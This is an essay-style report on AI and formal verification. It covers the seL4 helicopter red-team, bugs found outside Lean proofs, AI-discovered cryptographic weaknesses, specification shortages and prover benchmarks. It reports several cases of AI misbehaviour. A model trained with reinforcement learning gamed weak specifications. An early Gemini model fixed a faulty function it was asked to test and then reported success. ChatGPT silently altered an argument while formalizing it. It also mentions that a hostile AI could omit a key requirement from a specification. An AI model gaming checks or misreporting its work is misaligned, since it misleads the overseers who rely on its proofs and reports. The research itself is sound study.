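The best evidence that verification can stop real attackers comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel that engineers verified by hand. The kernel keeps the programs on a computer apart, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot use it to control the rest. When the seL4 team completed its main proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of code. Early use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144. Heavier testing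 would have found some of those, but probably not all.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a tougher test. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The engineers left some old software unverified but used seL4 to isolate it from the systems that mattered for flight. They also rewrote some critical code in languages that rule out common errors.

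A red team (friendly hackers who play the attacker) then spent six weeks trying to take over the helicopter. The team started with control of one part of the onboard computer system, which is more than a real attacker could expect, but never reached the flight controls. In a test flight in February 2017, attacks from the camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

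Before the programme, hackers could have taken over the helicopter easily, so the improvement was large. It is unclear how much of it came from proof, because the engineers also divided the system into compartments, and nobody attacked a helicopter with the same compartments and an unverified kernel. Six weeks of human effort is a mild test by the standards of 2026, when AI agents can look for flaws around the clock. If the isolation proof is right, though, the agents would have to look for flaws outside what it covers, for example in the hardware or the radio link.

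### Flaws outside the proof

AI has made this sort of work much easier to repeat. clawdbytes' *When AI writes the software who verifies it* (2026), a copy of an essay by Lean's creator, reports that Amazon's cloud division has verified Cedar, which controls who may access what, and that Microsoft is using Lean to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt. It also credits Kim Morrison with the experiment in which Claude converted the compression library zlib to Lean.

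The main theorem about the converted zlib illustrates what a proof covers. In the version that de Moura presented in May 2026, it states that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. By June, according to slides from Lean FRO, the user could choose the size limit. Ordinary users need this guarantee that their data will be recovered. But the theorem covers only files that this compressor produced, and an attacker would send a file that no normal compressor would produce.

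A researcher then attacked the verified program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. In 105 million runs, the code converted to Lean had no memory errors, according to figures quoted by the link blog jmason.ie (2026). The researcher found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One let an attacker make the program stop working, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other, reported in the researcher's kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, was a buffer overflow, a type of memory error that attackers can often exploit. It was in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

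For software that reads files from strangers, 105 million runs without a memory error is a very good result, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look for flaws. As more programs share one proof system and one runtime, a flaw in either becomes more useful to an attacker, although a single fix also protects all of those programs.

Attackers and defenders can also both look for bugs in the proof checker. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a bug in every stable version of Lean through 4.33.1, which the next release candidate fixed. Someone who knew of the bug earlier might have been able to pass off unsafe code as proved safe, unless the recipient also used an independent checker.

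### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

The most serious evidence that mathematical AI can help attackers comes from a joint statement published on 5 December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies had reported them to the US government. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said that the public faces no immediate threat.

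Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the main point two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation is more an expert second opinion than an independent finding.

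Outsiders can only guess how bad the weaknesses are. VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Tsai collects experts' guesses about which algorithms are affected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), but neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed any of them.

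According to the joint statement, the findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. But on 30 November Anthropic published a separate theoretical attack, also discovered with AI, on the kind of mathematics that two of these standards use. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explains that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size and does not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, still quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run". The new standards look much safer than the old ones, but nobody has proved them secure.

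The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch immediately. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the agency's request. VandeHei is less sure that all three did. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first.

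### Why proved code is less exposed

Public-key cryptography lets two strangers communicate securely without agreeing on a secret key beforehand. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Cryptographers do prove theorems about such systems, but a typical theorem has the form

$$\text{someone can break the system quickly} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{someone can solve problem } P \text{ quickly}.$$

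The theorem is that the system is secure if the problem $P$ is hard. If a mathematician or an AI finds a fast way to solve $P$, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees security. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI might break public-key encryption because such encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis the following month showed that a faster algorithm can exist even when nobody has found one for decades.

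Proving the hardness assumptions would remove this danger, but it is extremely difficult, because a proof that a public-key system is secure against all fast attacks would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The one-time pad, a well-known encryption method, needs no such assumption, but its secret key must be as long as the message and can be used only once.

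If `mergeSort` provably returns a sorted list, no discovery in mathematics will make it return an unsorted one. That guarantee still depends on the kernel, the compiler and the hardware, but it doesn't rest on an unproved assumption that could fail if someone finds a clever algorithm, as much of cryptography does. Better mathematical AI therefore makes proved code easier to produce without weakening it, while giving attackers new ways to test cryptography's unproved assumptions. Attackers don't need a formal proof, because they can try a new method on small keys and see whether it works.

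This is awkward for the verification programme, because much of what people want to verify uses cryptography. A proof that Signal's protocol keeps messages private has to assume that the underlying encryption is hard to break. Ammann's proposal to use cryptographic authentication to tie a safety proof to a particular AI system depends on similar assumptions. If these assumptions are false, a fully verified system could accept a forged signature and still meet its specification.

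Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks AI tools might also discover fundamental limits on what it takes to break a cryptographic system, which would replace some assumptions with theorems. That would help defenders a great deal, but the results published in 2026 have mostly helped attackers.

### Is finding a weakness first a defence?

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that AI theorem proving helps defenders more than attackers, because discovering weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and because people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive attempts to break them. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, agrees. She thinks companies should be careful about what they disclose, but that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

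A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a friendly laboratory finds a weakness, defenders need $D$ months to replace the affected system, and an adversary would find the same weakness after $R$ months. If defenders start at once, the system is exposed for

$$\max(0,\; D - R) \text{ months}.$$

If nobody friendly had looked, defenders would start only after noticing the adversary's attacks, which might take another $N$ months, so the exposure would last $N + D$ months. With invented values of 36 for $D$, 24 for $R$ and 12 for $N$, looking first cuts the exposure from 48 months to 12. Looking may also help the adversary, because the announcement reveals that there is something to find. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. But even if the adversary stole the whole method on the first day, the exposure would be 36 months, which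 is less than 48.

The result changes if the adversary would otherwise have found the weakness only after the system had been replaced, because the search then creates a danger that would not have existed. This is a real possibility, since governments already planned to replace today's public-key cryptography because of quantum computers. The model also leaves out encrypted messages that adversaries have already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, and new encryption can't protect those copies.

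So the case for looking depends on how soon others would find the same things. Geo News reports that the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working on cryptography during the pause, and if those estimates apply to this kind of research, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to decide how such sensitive work is done. A short pause to secure the findings against theft seems reasonable, but a long one makes sense only if rivals pause too.

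### Discovery in months, replacement in years

OpenAI and Anthropic have not revealed how long their discoveries took. VandeHei dates the private conversations with the government to the summer, so at most about half a year passed between the first reports and the public warning. Replacing the affected cryptography will take much longer in most places:

| Who has to switch | Target for completing the switch |
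|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, brought forward from several years away |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030, brought forward from 2035 |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030, unchanged since the discovery |

A software bug usually needs one patch, but changing an encryption algorithm means changing every device that uses it. Operators first have to find out where they use the old algorithms, and some equipment can't be updated. Otto reports that the NSA tells organisations in its guidance to make an inventory and decide what to do about unpatchable equipment. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also recommends planning for further changes, since cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to.

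Ordinary internet users are in a better position. According to Martin, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get the new protection without doing anything. The long delays are mostly in old, specialised or poorly funded systems, which include much critical infrastructure.

A 90-day lead covers only about 6 per cent of the time between the British confirmation and the end of 2030. A theoretical weakness may be far from a practical attack, so defenders probably have more time than this suggests, but they can't count on it.

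Using existing models to look for weaknesses gives defenders a warning. Speeding up mathematical AI lets everyone find weaknesses sooner, while most of the work of replacing the old standards takes as long as before. The harm would be mostly temporary, shrinking as organisations adopted the new standards, but it would come while verified software is still rare.

AI can shorten part of the replacement work by finding old algorithms in source code, writing new cryptographic libraries and proving that they implement the standards correctly. It can do little about an old power station controller that nobody can update. Some funders, including ARIA, have moved towards cybersecurity. A funder who wants automated proof to help defenders first would do better to pay for verified replacements, built with existing provers, than for a prover that is better at mathematics in general.

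## How far does the shortage of specifications limit the benefit?

A verified replacement for old software is only as good as the specification its engineers proved it meets. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that it return an ordered list, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. Most people spot that mistake quickly, but similar ones are easy to miss in unfamiliar code, and most programs have no formal specification at all. Even a perfect prover could therefore leave much of the benefit unrealized. How much depends on what share of the work goes into specifications and whether AI can do that work too.

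### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A typical specification has a precondition $P$, which describes the inputs that a program must handle, and a postcondition $Q$, which relates each input to an acceptable output. To verify a program $C$, someone proves that

$$\text{for every } x: \quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, C(x)).$$

If $Q$ is too weak, bad programs pass. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two arrays $a$ and $b$ have in common. It required the result $r$ to contain no duplicates and to satisfy

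$$\text{for every } x: \quad x \in r \Rightarrow (x \in a \text{ and } x \in b).$$

Expert reviewers rated this specification "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The correction replaced $\Rightarrow$ with $\Leftrightarrow$, which also requires every shared element to appear in the result.

If the precondition $P$ is too strict, the theorem is true but useless. When no input satisfies $P$, every program meets the specification. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a specification with an overly strict precondition in *Beyond Type-checking*. Its postcondition accepted all the correct outputs in their tests and rejected all the wrong ones, but its precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle.

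Weak specifications can also spoil training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write verified programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds much of each proof automatically. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1, but Tan found that some of the programs exploited weak specifications. One specification required only that the answer be at least zero, so the model wrote a program that returned zero. Another included a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program just called it.

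Tan calls this specification hacking. Tan examined only five problems in detail, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from specification hacking. Tan then had Claude rate a broader set of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 that looked faithful to their descriptions, gave away little of the solution and were not too easy. Training on those tasks raised the held-out reward to at most 0.247.

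Proof engineers describe other ways that proved work can be poor. An AI may replace a complicated program with a simpler one and prove that correct, even though the bugs were in the parts it left out. When some of these engineers asked an early Gemini model to test a deliberately faulty sorting function, the model repaired the function, tested the repaired version and reported success. A proof may also rest on a convenient assumption, such as that the program always finishes. A formal model can be accurate but so awkward that proving anything further about it is very hard. The kernel cannot detect any of these problems, so engineers have to read the theorem and its assumptions, and run the original program alongside the formal version to see whether they behave the same way.

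### A cap on the savings

Suppose that verifying a program costs 100 units, of which 30 go on writing and reviewing the specification and 70 on the proof. If proof becomes 100 times cheaper, the total falls to $30 + 0.7 = 30.7$, so the whole job is about 3.3 times cheaper. Further progress in proving hardly matters after that, because even free proof leaves a cost of 30. In general, if specification takes a share $s$ of the cost and proof becomes $k$ times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of

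$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k},$$

which can never exceed $1/s$.

Nobody has good figures for $s$. According to *please measure verification burden*, project managers at verification companies might guess that a program that took two engineer-months to write needs two to three years of a postdoctoral researcher's time to prove, provided the specification is easy to obtain, and then turn out to be wrong. If the specification took two months and the proof 30, the cap would be 16, far higher than 3.3. But specifications can also take a long time. Tan reports that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a frontier result in mathematics, a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

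Reading the specification takes time as well. The specification of the seL4 kernel is 5,000 lines long, according to *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), a set of notes on an April lecture by Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois. Someone who wants to know what the proof guarantees has to read those lines instead of about 9,000 lines of C, so verification saves less than half the reading. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that checking a formal statement takes dramatically less effort than checking a proof. That is clearly true of Miranda's example, Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof of hundreds of pages. For software the saving is often much smaller, since people would otherwise review and test the code, which may not be much longer than its specification.

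The cap applies to the cost of each project, but lower costs may lead to many more projects. A company that values verification of its software at 40 units will not pay 100 for it but will pay 30.7. If many companies are in this position, a threefold fall in cost could increase the amount of verified software far more than threefold. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to turn formal verification from a fringe pursuit into a normal part of software engineering. A proof specialist at the software company Tweag (2026) tried the approach on a small project and found the AI's proofs very promising, but doubted that generating code to fit a tight specification is an efficient way to program.

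AI can raise the cap by drafting specifications. Suppose writing accounts for 20 of the 30 units and review for 10. If AI reduces the writing to zero, the total falls to 10.7 units, a reduction by a factor of about 9.3. But an unfamiliar draft is harder to review than one's own work. If review now takes 20 units, the factor is only 4.8. A company could save nearly all the units by skipping the review, but then nobody would know whether the proved statement was the right one.

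Leaving specifications to AI is riskier still if the AI might be hostile, because it could omit the requirement that would have stopped it. One Lean user writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them are accidental. People may also lose a source of feedback when AI writes the proofs. As someone in Dodds's audience pointed out, a statement that is suspiciously easy to prove is probably too weak, while one that is impossible to prove probably doesn't match the code. Engineers discover this by working on the proof themselves, so an AI that takes over the work needs to report any such signs to them.

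### Success when people supply the specification

Tegmark's much-quoted success rates for vericoding (82 per cent in Dafny, 44 in Rust and 27 in Lean) come from *A benchmark for vericoding* by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025). They gave nine general models a formal specification for each task and asked for a program with a proof. A model usually had five attempts and saw the error messages from the failed ones. The quoted rates count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 30.9 in Rust and 17.9 in Lean.

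The researchers also inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from other languages. So in roughly a quarter of the sampled successes, the model had solved a different task from the one intended.

These success rates are now out of date. The clearest evidence of progress comes from VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. In one part, a model must prove that a given program meets its specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 proved 4.9 per cent of these statements in one attempt each. By December, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, had settled 96.8 per cent. In 2026 Logical Intelligence reported that its prover, Aleph, scored 100 per cent, and 94 per cent on a benchmark drawn from real software. Scores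 are lower on harder tasks and for less specialised systems. *AlgoVeri*, which uses 77 classical algorithms, reports that the general model Gemini-3 Flash scored 40.3 per cent in Dafny.

Harmonic's score counts disproofs as well as proofs. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports that the system proved 160 statements and disproved 23 by finding counterexamples. In those 23 cases, about an eighth of the benchmark, the program did not match its specification, although at least two of VERINA's creators had reviewed every task by hand.

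### Success when AI writes the specification

VERINA also tests whether a model can write a specification from an English description. In May 2025, o3 did this correctly for 52.3 per cent of tasks, more than ten times its success rate for proofs. At that time, the shortage of proofs was clearly a tighter limit than the shortage of specifications, at least for small programs. Provers have since improved so much that this is no longer true of VERINA.

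*CLEVER* (2025) sets a stricter test with 161 tasks in Lean. A model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, then write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. In the original evaluation, no method completed more than one task from beginning to end.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with three coding agents and found that much of the fault lay with the benchmark. The human-written specifications were arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 tasks, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 13 other tasks, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning, and the agent chose a different one from the reference. Over several runs, Claude wrote valid-looking specifications for 159 tasks, but the benchmark accepted only 67 of them. On tasks with sound specifications,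 the best agent completed up to 96.2 per cent of the whole process.

The figure of 159 relies on the agent's own judgement, which the researchers checked for obvious errors. Even so, AI now seems at least as good as the benchmark's creators at specifying small functions. This is encouraging, but small functions are the easy case. VERINA's median specification is four lines long, and its creators had already rewritten vague descriptions to make the requirements clear.

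Automatically telling a good specification from a bad one remains difficult. In Nair and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a specification that Lean accepted for between 85 and 96 per cent of VERINA's tasks, depending on the setup, but acceptance shows only that a specification is well-formed Lean. A draft can be compared with a reference specification, but a failed search for an equivalence proof does not show that the two differ, and in real work there is no reference.

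### Lahiri's programme

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, gives an example of an unclear request. Someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping any number that appeared twice. Only the user knows which is right, so a better prover would not help.

Lahiri proposes a research programme called intent formalization, in which AI turns informal requests into specifications that a computer can check. Autoformalization usually starts from a complete text. A user's request is incomplete, so the AI also has to find out what is missing. Lahiri does not think that every program needs a full proof, and describes a range of options:

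| Kind of specification | Example | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4 | A computer runs the program on chosen inputs |
| Code contracts | Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | The program checks the rule each time it runs |
| Logical contracts | Rules about all possible inputs, in a language such as Dafny | A verifier proves them |
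| Domain-specific languages | A complete description of a network message format | A tool generates correct code from it |

Tests can also check the specification itself before anyone has written the program. A good specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. For example, a program that finds the elements common to [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should return [2, 3]. GPT-4's specification rejects the wrong outputs [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3], but it accepts [2] and the empty list. The corrected version rejects all four. Lahiri used automated checks of this kind to find the flaw that the expert reviewers had missed.

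Another tool, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user to approve or reject a possible output. In a study with 15 professional developers, they correctly judged AI-written code 84 per cent of the time with the tool, up from 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the developers only had to answer a few concrete questions, without reading any formal logic.

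Results on larger software are more modest. AI-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. 3DGen did better in a narrow field, turning informal standards documents into verified parsers for 20 network formats. Lahiri lists seven open problems, several of which concern the gap between benchmark functions and ordinary software development. For example, programmers mostly change existing code, so a specification has to describe what should change and what should stay the same. It is also unclear what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

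### Systems that nobody can specify

Dodds is more pessimistic about some kinds of software. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025), Dodds distinguishes difficult problems from merely expensive ones. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it because they have already verified another compiler. Nobody knows how to begin verifying the Chrome browser, because nobody can state precisely what a browser should do.

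Verification has had its main successes with compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (very small operating-system kernels such as seL4), which suit it because they have clear boundaries and people largely agree on what they should do. Dodds expects that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

PDF shows that a file format can be hard to specify even when it has a well-maintained public standard. Galois spent several years trying to formalize that standard. But programs that create PDFs often break it, and every PDF reader repairs the mistakes in its own way because users blame the reader when a file won't open. In a large collection of files, most were neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. The finished specification neither matched how existing readers behave nor settled how they should behave.

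Galois's clients often have the same problem. They may have a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of requirements. When engineers find a conflict between the document and the software, the client may reply that it doesn't matter or that someone changed the plan six months ago. Clients often can't say whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour. In such cases, somebody has to decide what the system should do before an AI can formalize it.

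This is a strong argument against complete specifications, but it doesn't rule out partial ones. A company can't say exactly which files count as PDFs, but it can require that no file, however malformed, makes the PDF reader run an attacker's code.

### Ways around the shortage

Some properties are useful for nearly every program, so people need to specify them only once. Memory safety is the best example. If a specification takes 30 units to write and 1,000 programs share it, each program's share is 0.03 units. Adding 0.7 units for proof brings verification to 0.73 units per program, 137 times less than the original 100. In the abstract for the April lecture *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?*, Dodds (2026) suggests that cheap mathematical reasoning could remove entire classes of bugs in this way.

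Even a proof of memory safety may need many smaller specifications inside the program, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested specifications that three models wrote for 303 C functions. Only 31.4 per cent of the results passed verification, and the rate was near 12 per cent for functions with loops or concurrency. One of the models was Gemini 2.5, so newer systems would probably do better. More importantly, people do not have to review most of these smaller specifications, because if one is wrong, the proof normally fails and the AI can try again. People mainly have to judge the outermost specification, which states what the whole program guarantees.

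Generic properties don't cover what a particular program is for. A memory-safe banking program can still send money to the wrong account. But some programs also have short specifications for their main purpose. The theorem about zlib, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, takes a few lines however complicated the compression is. An old program can also serve as the specification for a faster version, although the new version will then inherit the old one's mistakes.

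Reusing verified components similarly spreads out the work of specifying them. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, this has worked less well than it should so far because verified systems are mostly isolated from one another. Each component has to guarantee what the next one assumes. If one component guarantees a sorted list and the next assumes a sorted list without duplicates, the combined system can fail even though both proofs are correct.

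AI can also look for errors in a draft, and there is good evidence for this. Aristotle's 23 counterexamples and the 80 faulty specifications in CLEVER came from material that people had prepared carefully. A prover can check that a specification permits at least one output for every allowed input, and it can look for two different outputs that both satisfy the specification. In the common-elements example, the second check would immediately reveal the empty list. After the correction, it would produce [2, 3] and [3, 2], and the user could decide whether order matters. Better provers therefore also reduce the work of writing specifications, which the simple cap does not account for.

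These checks work best when someone can recognise a bad output when they see it. They are much worse at revealing a requirement that nobody has thought of. If the people who wrote the English description, the examples and the specification all forgot about denial-of-service attacks, the three can be consistent with each other while the program remains vulnerable.

### Where cheap proof pays off

The table gives a rough judgement of how severely the cap applies to different kinds of system.

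| System or property | Source of the specification | Does it escape the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety in any program | Written once for a whole language | Almost entirely |
| Faster version of an existing program | The old program | Mostly, but old mistakes remain |
| Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers for clean formats | Published standards and decades of research | Mostly |
| Small operating-system kernels | Experts, over thousands of lines | Partly; review remains slow |
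| Ordinary business software | Scattered documents and undecided questions | Only for selected properties |
| Browsers and PDF readers | No agreed source | Only for selected security properties |
| The behaviour of a general AI assistant | No agreed source | Hardly at all |

Software that confines an AI agent is moderately hard to specify. The main requirement can be short, for instance that the agent may read only certain files and contact only certain addresses. But according to the notes on Dodds's lecture, full verification would involve a permission system, a container, an operating system and the hardware, with a specification for every interface between them. The interfaces of today's large systems are poorly specified. Building a smaller system on a kernel such as seL4 would probably be easier than specifying everything that Linux does.

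The shortage of specifications limits the value of a faster prover, because software can be verified only once both the prover and the specification are ready. If a good enough prover for some system will exist in 2027 but its specification will not be ready until 2029, a grant that delivers the prover six months earlier does not make verification possible any sooner, and $m_v$ in the accounting rule is close to zero. The main exception is a prover that also helps people finish the specification sooner. Where good specifications already exist, general models can often write the proofs today, and progress depends more on whether someone pays for the work. The largest gains from better provers may therefore have already arrived for small, well-specified programs. For most other software, a month of work on specifications is likely to achieve more than a month of work on provers.

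## Formal or informal mathematics: which is the better safety investment?

Work on specifications may help software more, but some safety-minded funders will still want to speed up mathematical AI itself. They could fund general models that write informal proofs, specialised provers that write formal ones, or the tools that both depend on, such as libraries of definitions, proof checkers and autoformalization. These options differ in how useful they are for safety, how much they add to general capability, and how much of the work companies already do.

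### ByteDance's question

By late 2025 informal provers were so far ahead of formal ones that a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, asked whether formal proving with language models was still worth pursuing. The team's paper, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the gap with the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in ordinary prose, had scored almost perfectly on the 2024 competition. AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs in Lean, had solved only 56 per cent of PutnamBench, a set of 660 Putnam problems that are easier on average than those of 2024. It used about 500 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips per problem, which would come to about 900 chip-years for the whole set.

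AlphaProof, whose method Google DeepMind published in Nature in 2025, proposed one tactic at a time and waited for Lean's response before proposing the next. Other provers wrote a complete proof and submitted it once, so they got little feedback from Lean while writing it. Seed-Prover 1.5 works one lemma at a time, a lemma being a smaller result used to prove a larger one. When Lean accepts a lemma, the system stores it and can use it in later steps without proving it again.

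In the full system, a general model first writes an informal proof, and another model turns it into a Lean outline of lemmas whose proofs are still blank. The specialised prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it can do neither, the system writes an informal proof of that lemma and breaks the lemma into smaller ones.

| System | Effort per problem | Share of PutnamBench solved |
|---|---|---|
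| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) | 64 attempts | 13% |
| AlphaProof | 500 TPU-days | 56% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, Lean prover alone | 8 attempts of up to 8 rounds | 54% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 H20-days | 88% |

An H20 is an Nvidia chip, so the table doesn't give an exact ratio of compute, but the improvement over AlphaProof is clearly large. The full system also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam within nine hours, using up to 40 H20-days on each. It solved 80 per cent of a set of graduate problems and 33 per cent of a set at doctoral-exam level or beyond.

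The ByteDance team concluded that formal proving is still worthwhile, mainly because Lean lets a model explore freely and learn from feedback that is always accurate. The prover earned a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50 to nearly 90 per cent, while it made fewer tool calls. This is a good reason for an AI company to continue, but it should reassure a safety-minded funder less, because critics of mathematical AI are worried about creating such a good environment for training agents.

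### Specialists and general models

*MathAdv* compares specialised provers with general models on undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields, and finds that specialised training helped. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 21.9 per cent of the problems in Lean, about twice as many as DeepSeek-R1 (10.9 per cent) or OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (10.6 per cent).

The comparison makes specialised provers look better than they should, though. The scores for general models come from proofs written without feedback from Lean, and the researchers found that language models often misjudge what Lean will accept. A general model working as an agent can run the code to check. Hints in ordinary language also helped general models but could make specialised provers worse, which is a handicap when the best ideas are written in prose. ByteDance dealt with this by including problems with informal proof sketches in its training.

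By autumn 2026, general models were formalizing mathematics on a scale that made these percentages look dated. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completing a list of 100 challenges that had served as a benchmark for 20 years. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, had been formalizing a more modern proof of the same theorem. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model verify their own papers. A funder who pays for a specialised prover today is therefore competing with products that people can already buy.

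### From prose to Lean: Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how formal and informal proofs are now used together. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI began running an internal model on this and other famous problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

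After about 88 hours, the agents found a proof that a singularity can occur. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by Willison. Checking added about a fifth to the time. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

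The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, as Quanta Magazine reported, but it did not verify the paper that people would read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that they differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs $m+5$. The Lean proof is valid with its weaker lemma. The paper's stronger lemma might also be right, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but Lean has not checked it.

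They also show how such differences arise. They gave ChatGPT a false argument for a true statement, that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

The argument wrongly factorised the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. The proof correctly showed that the theorem is true, but it would have misled someone who wanted to know whether the original argument was sound.

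### Released in Lean: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis has no published prose proof to compare with the Lean version. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November 2026. The proof adapts a method that had settled a similar question about curves over finite number systems, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for carrying it over. Alpöge admits to not yet having mastered large parts of the argument.

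Outsiders checked in a day what had taken about six weeks to produce. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical copies of the raw proof. The checkers then worked on these copies, which are plain data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two separate tools found that the theorem the code proves matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Maier notes that some of the slowest checks were still running on the morning of 22 November, but that none had rejected the proof.

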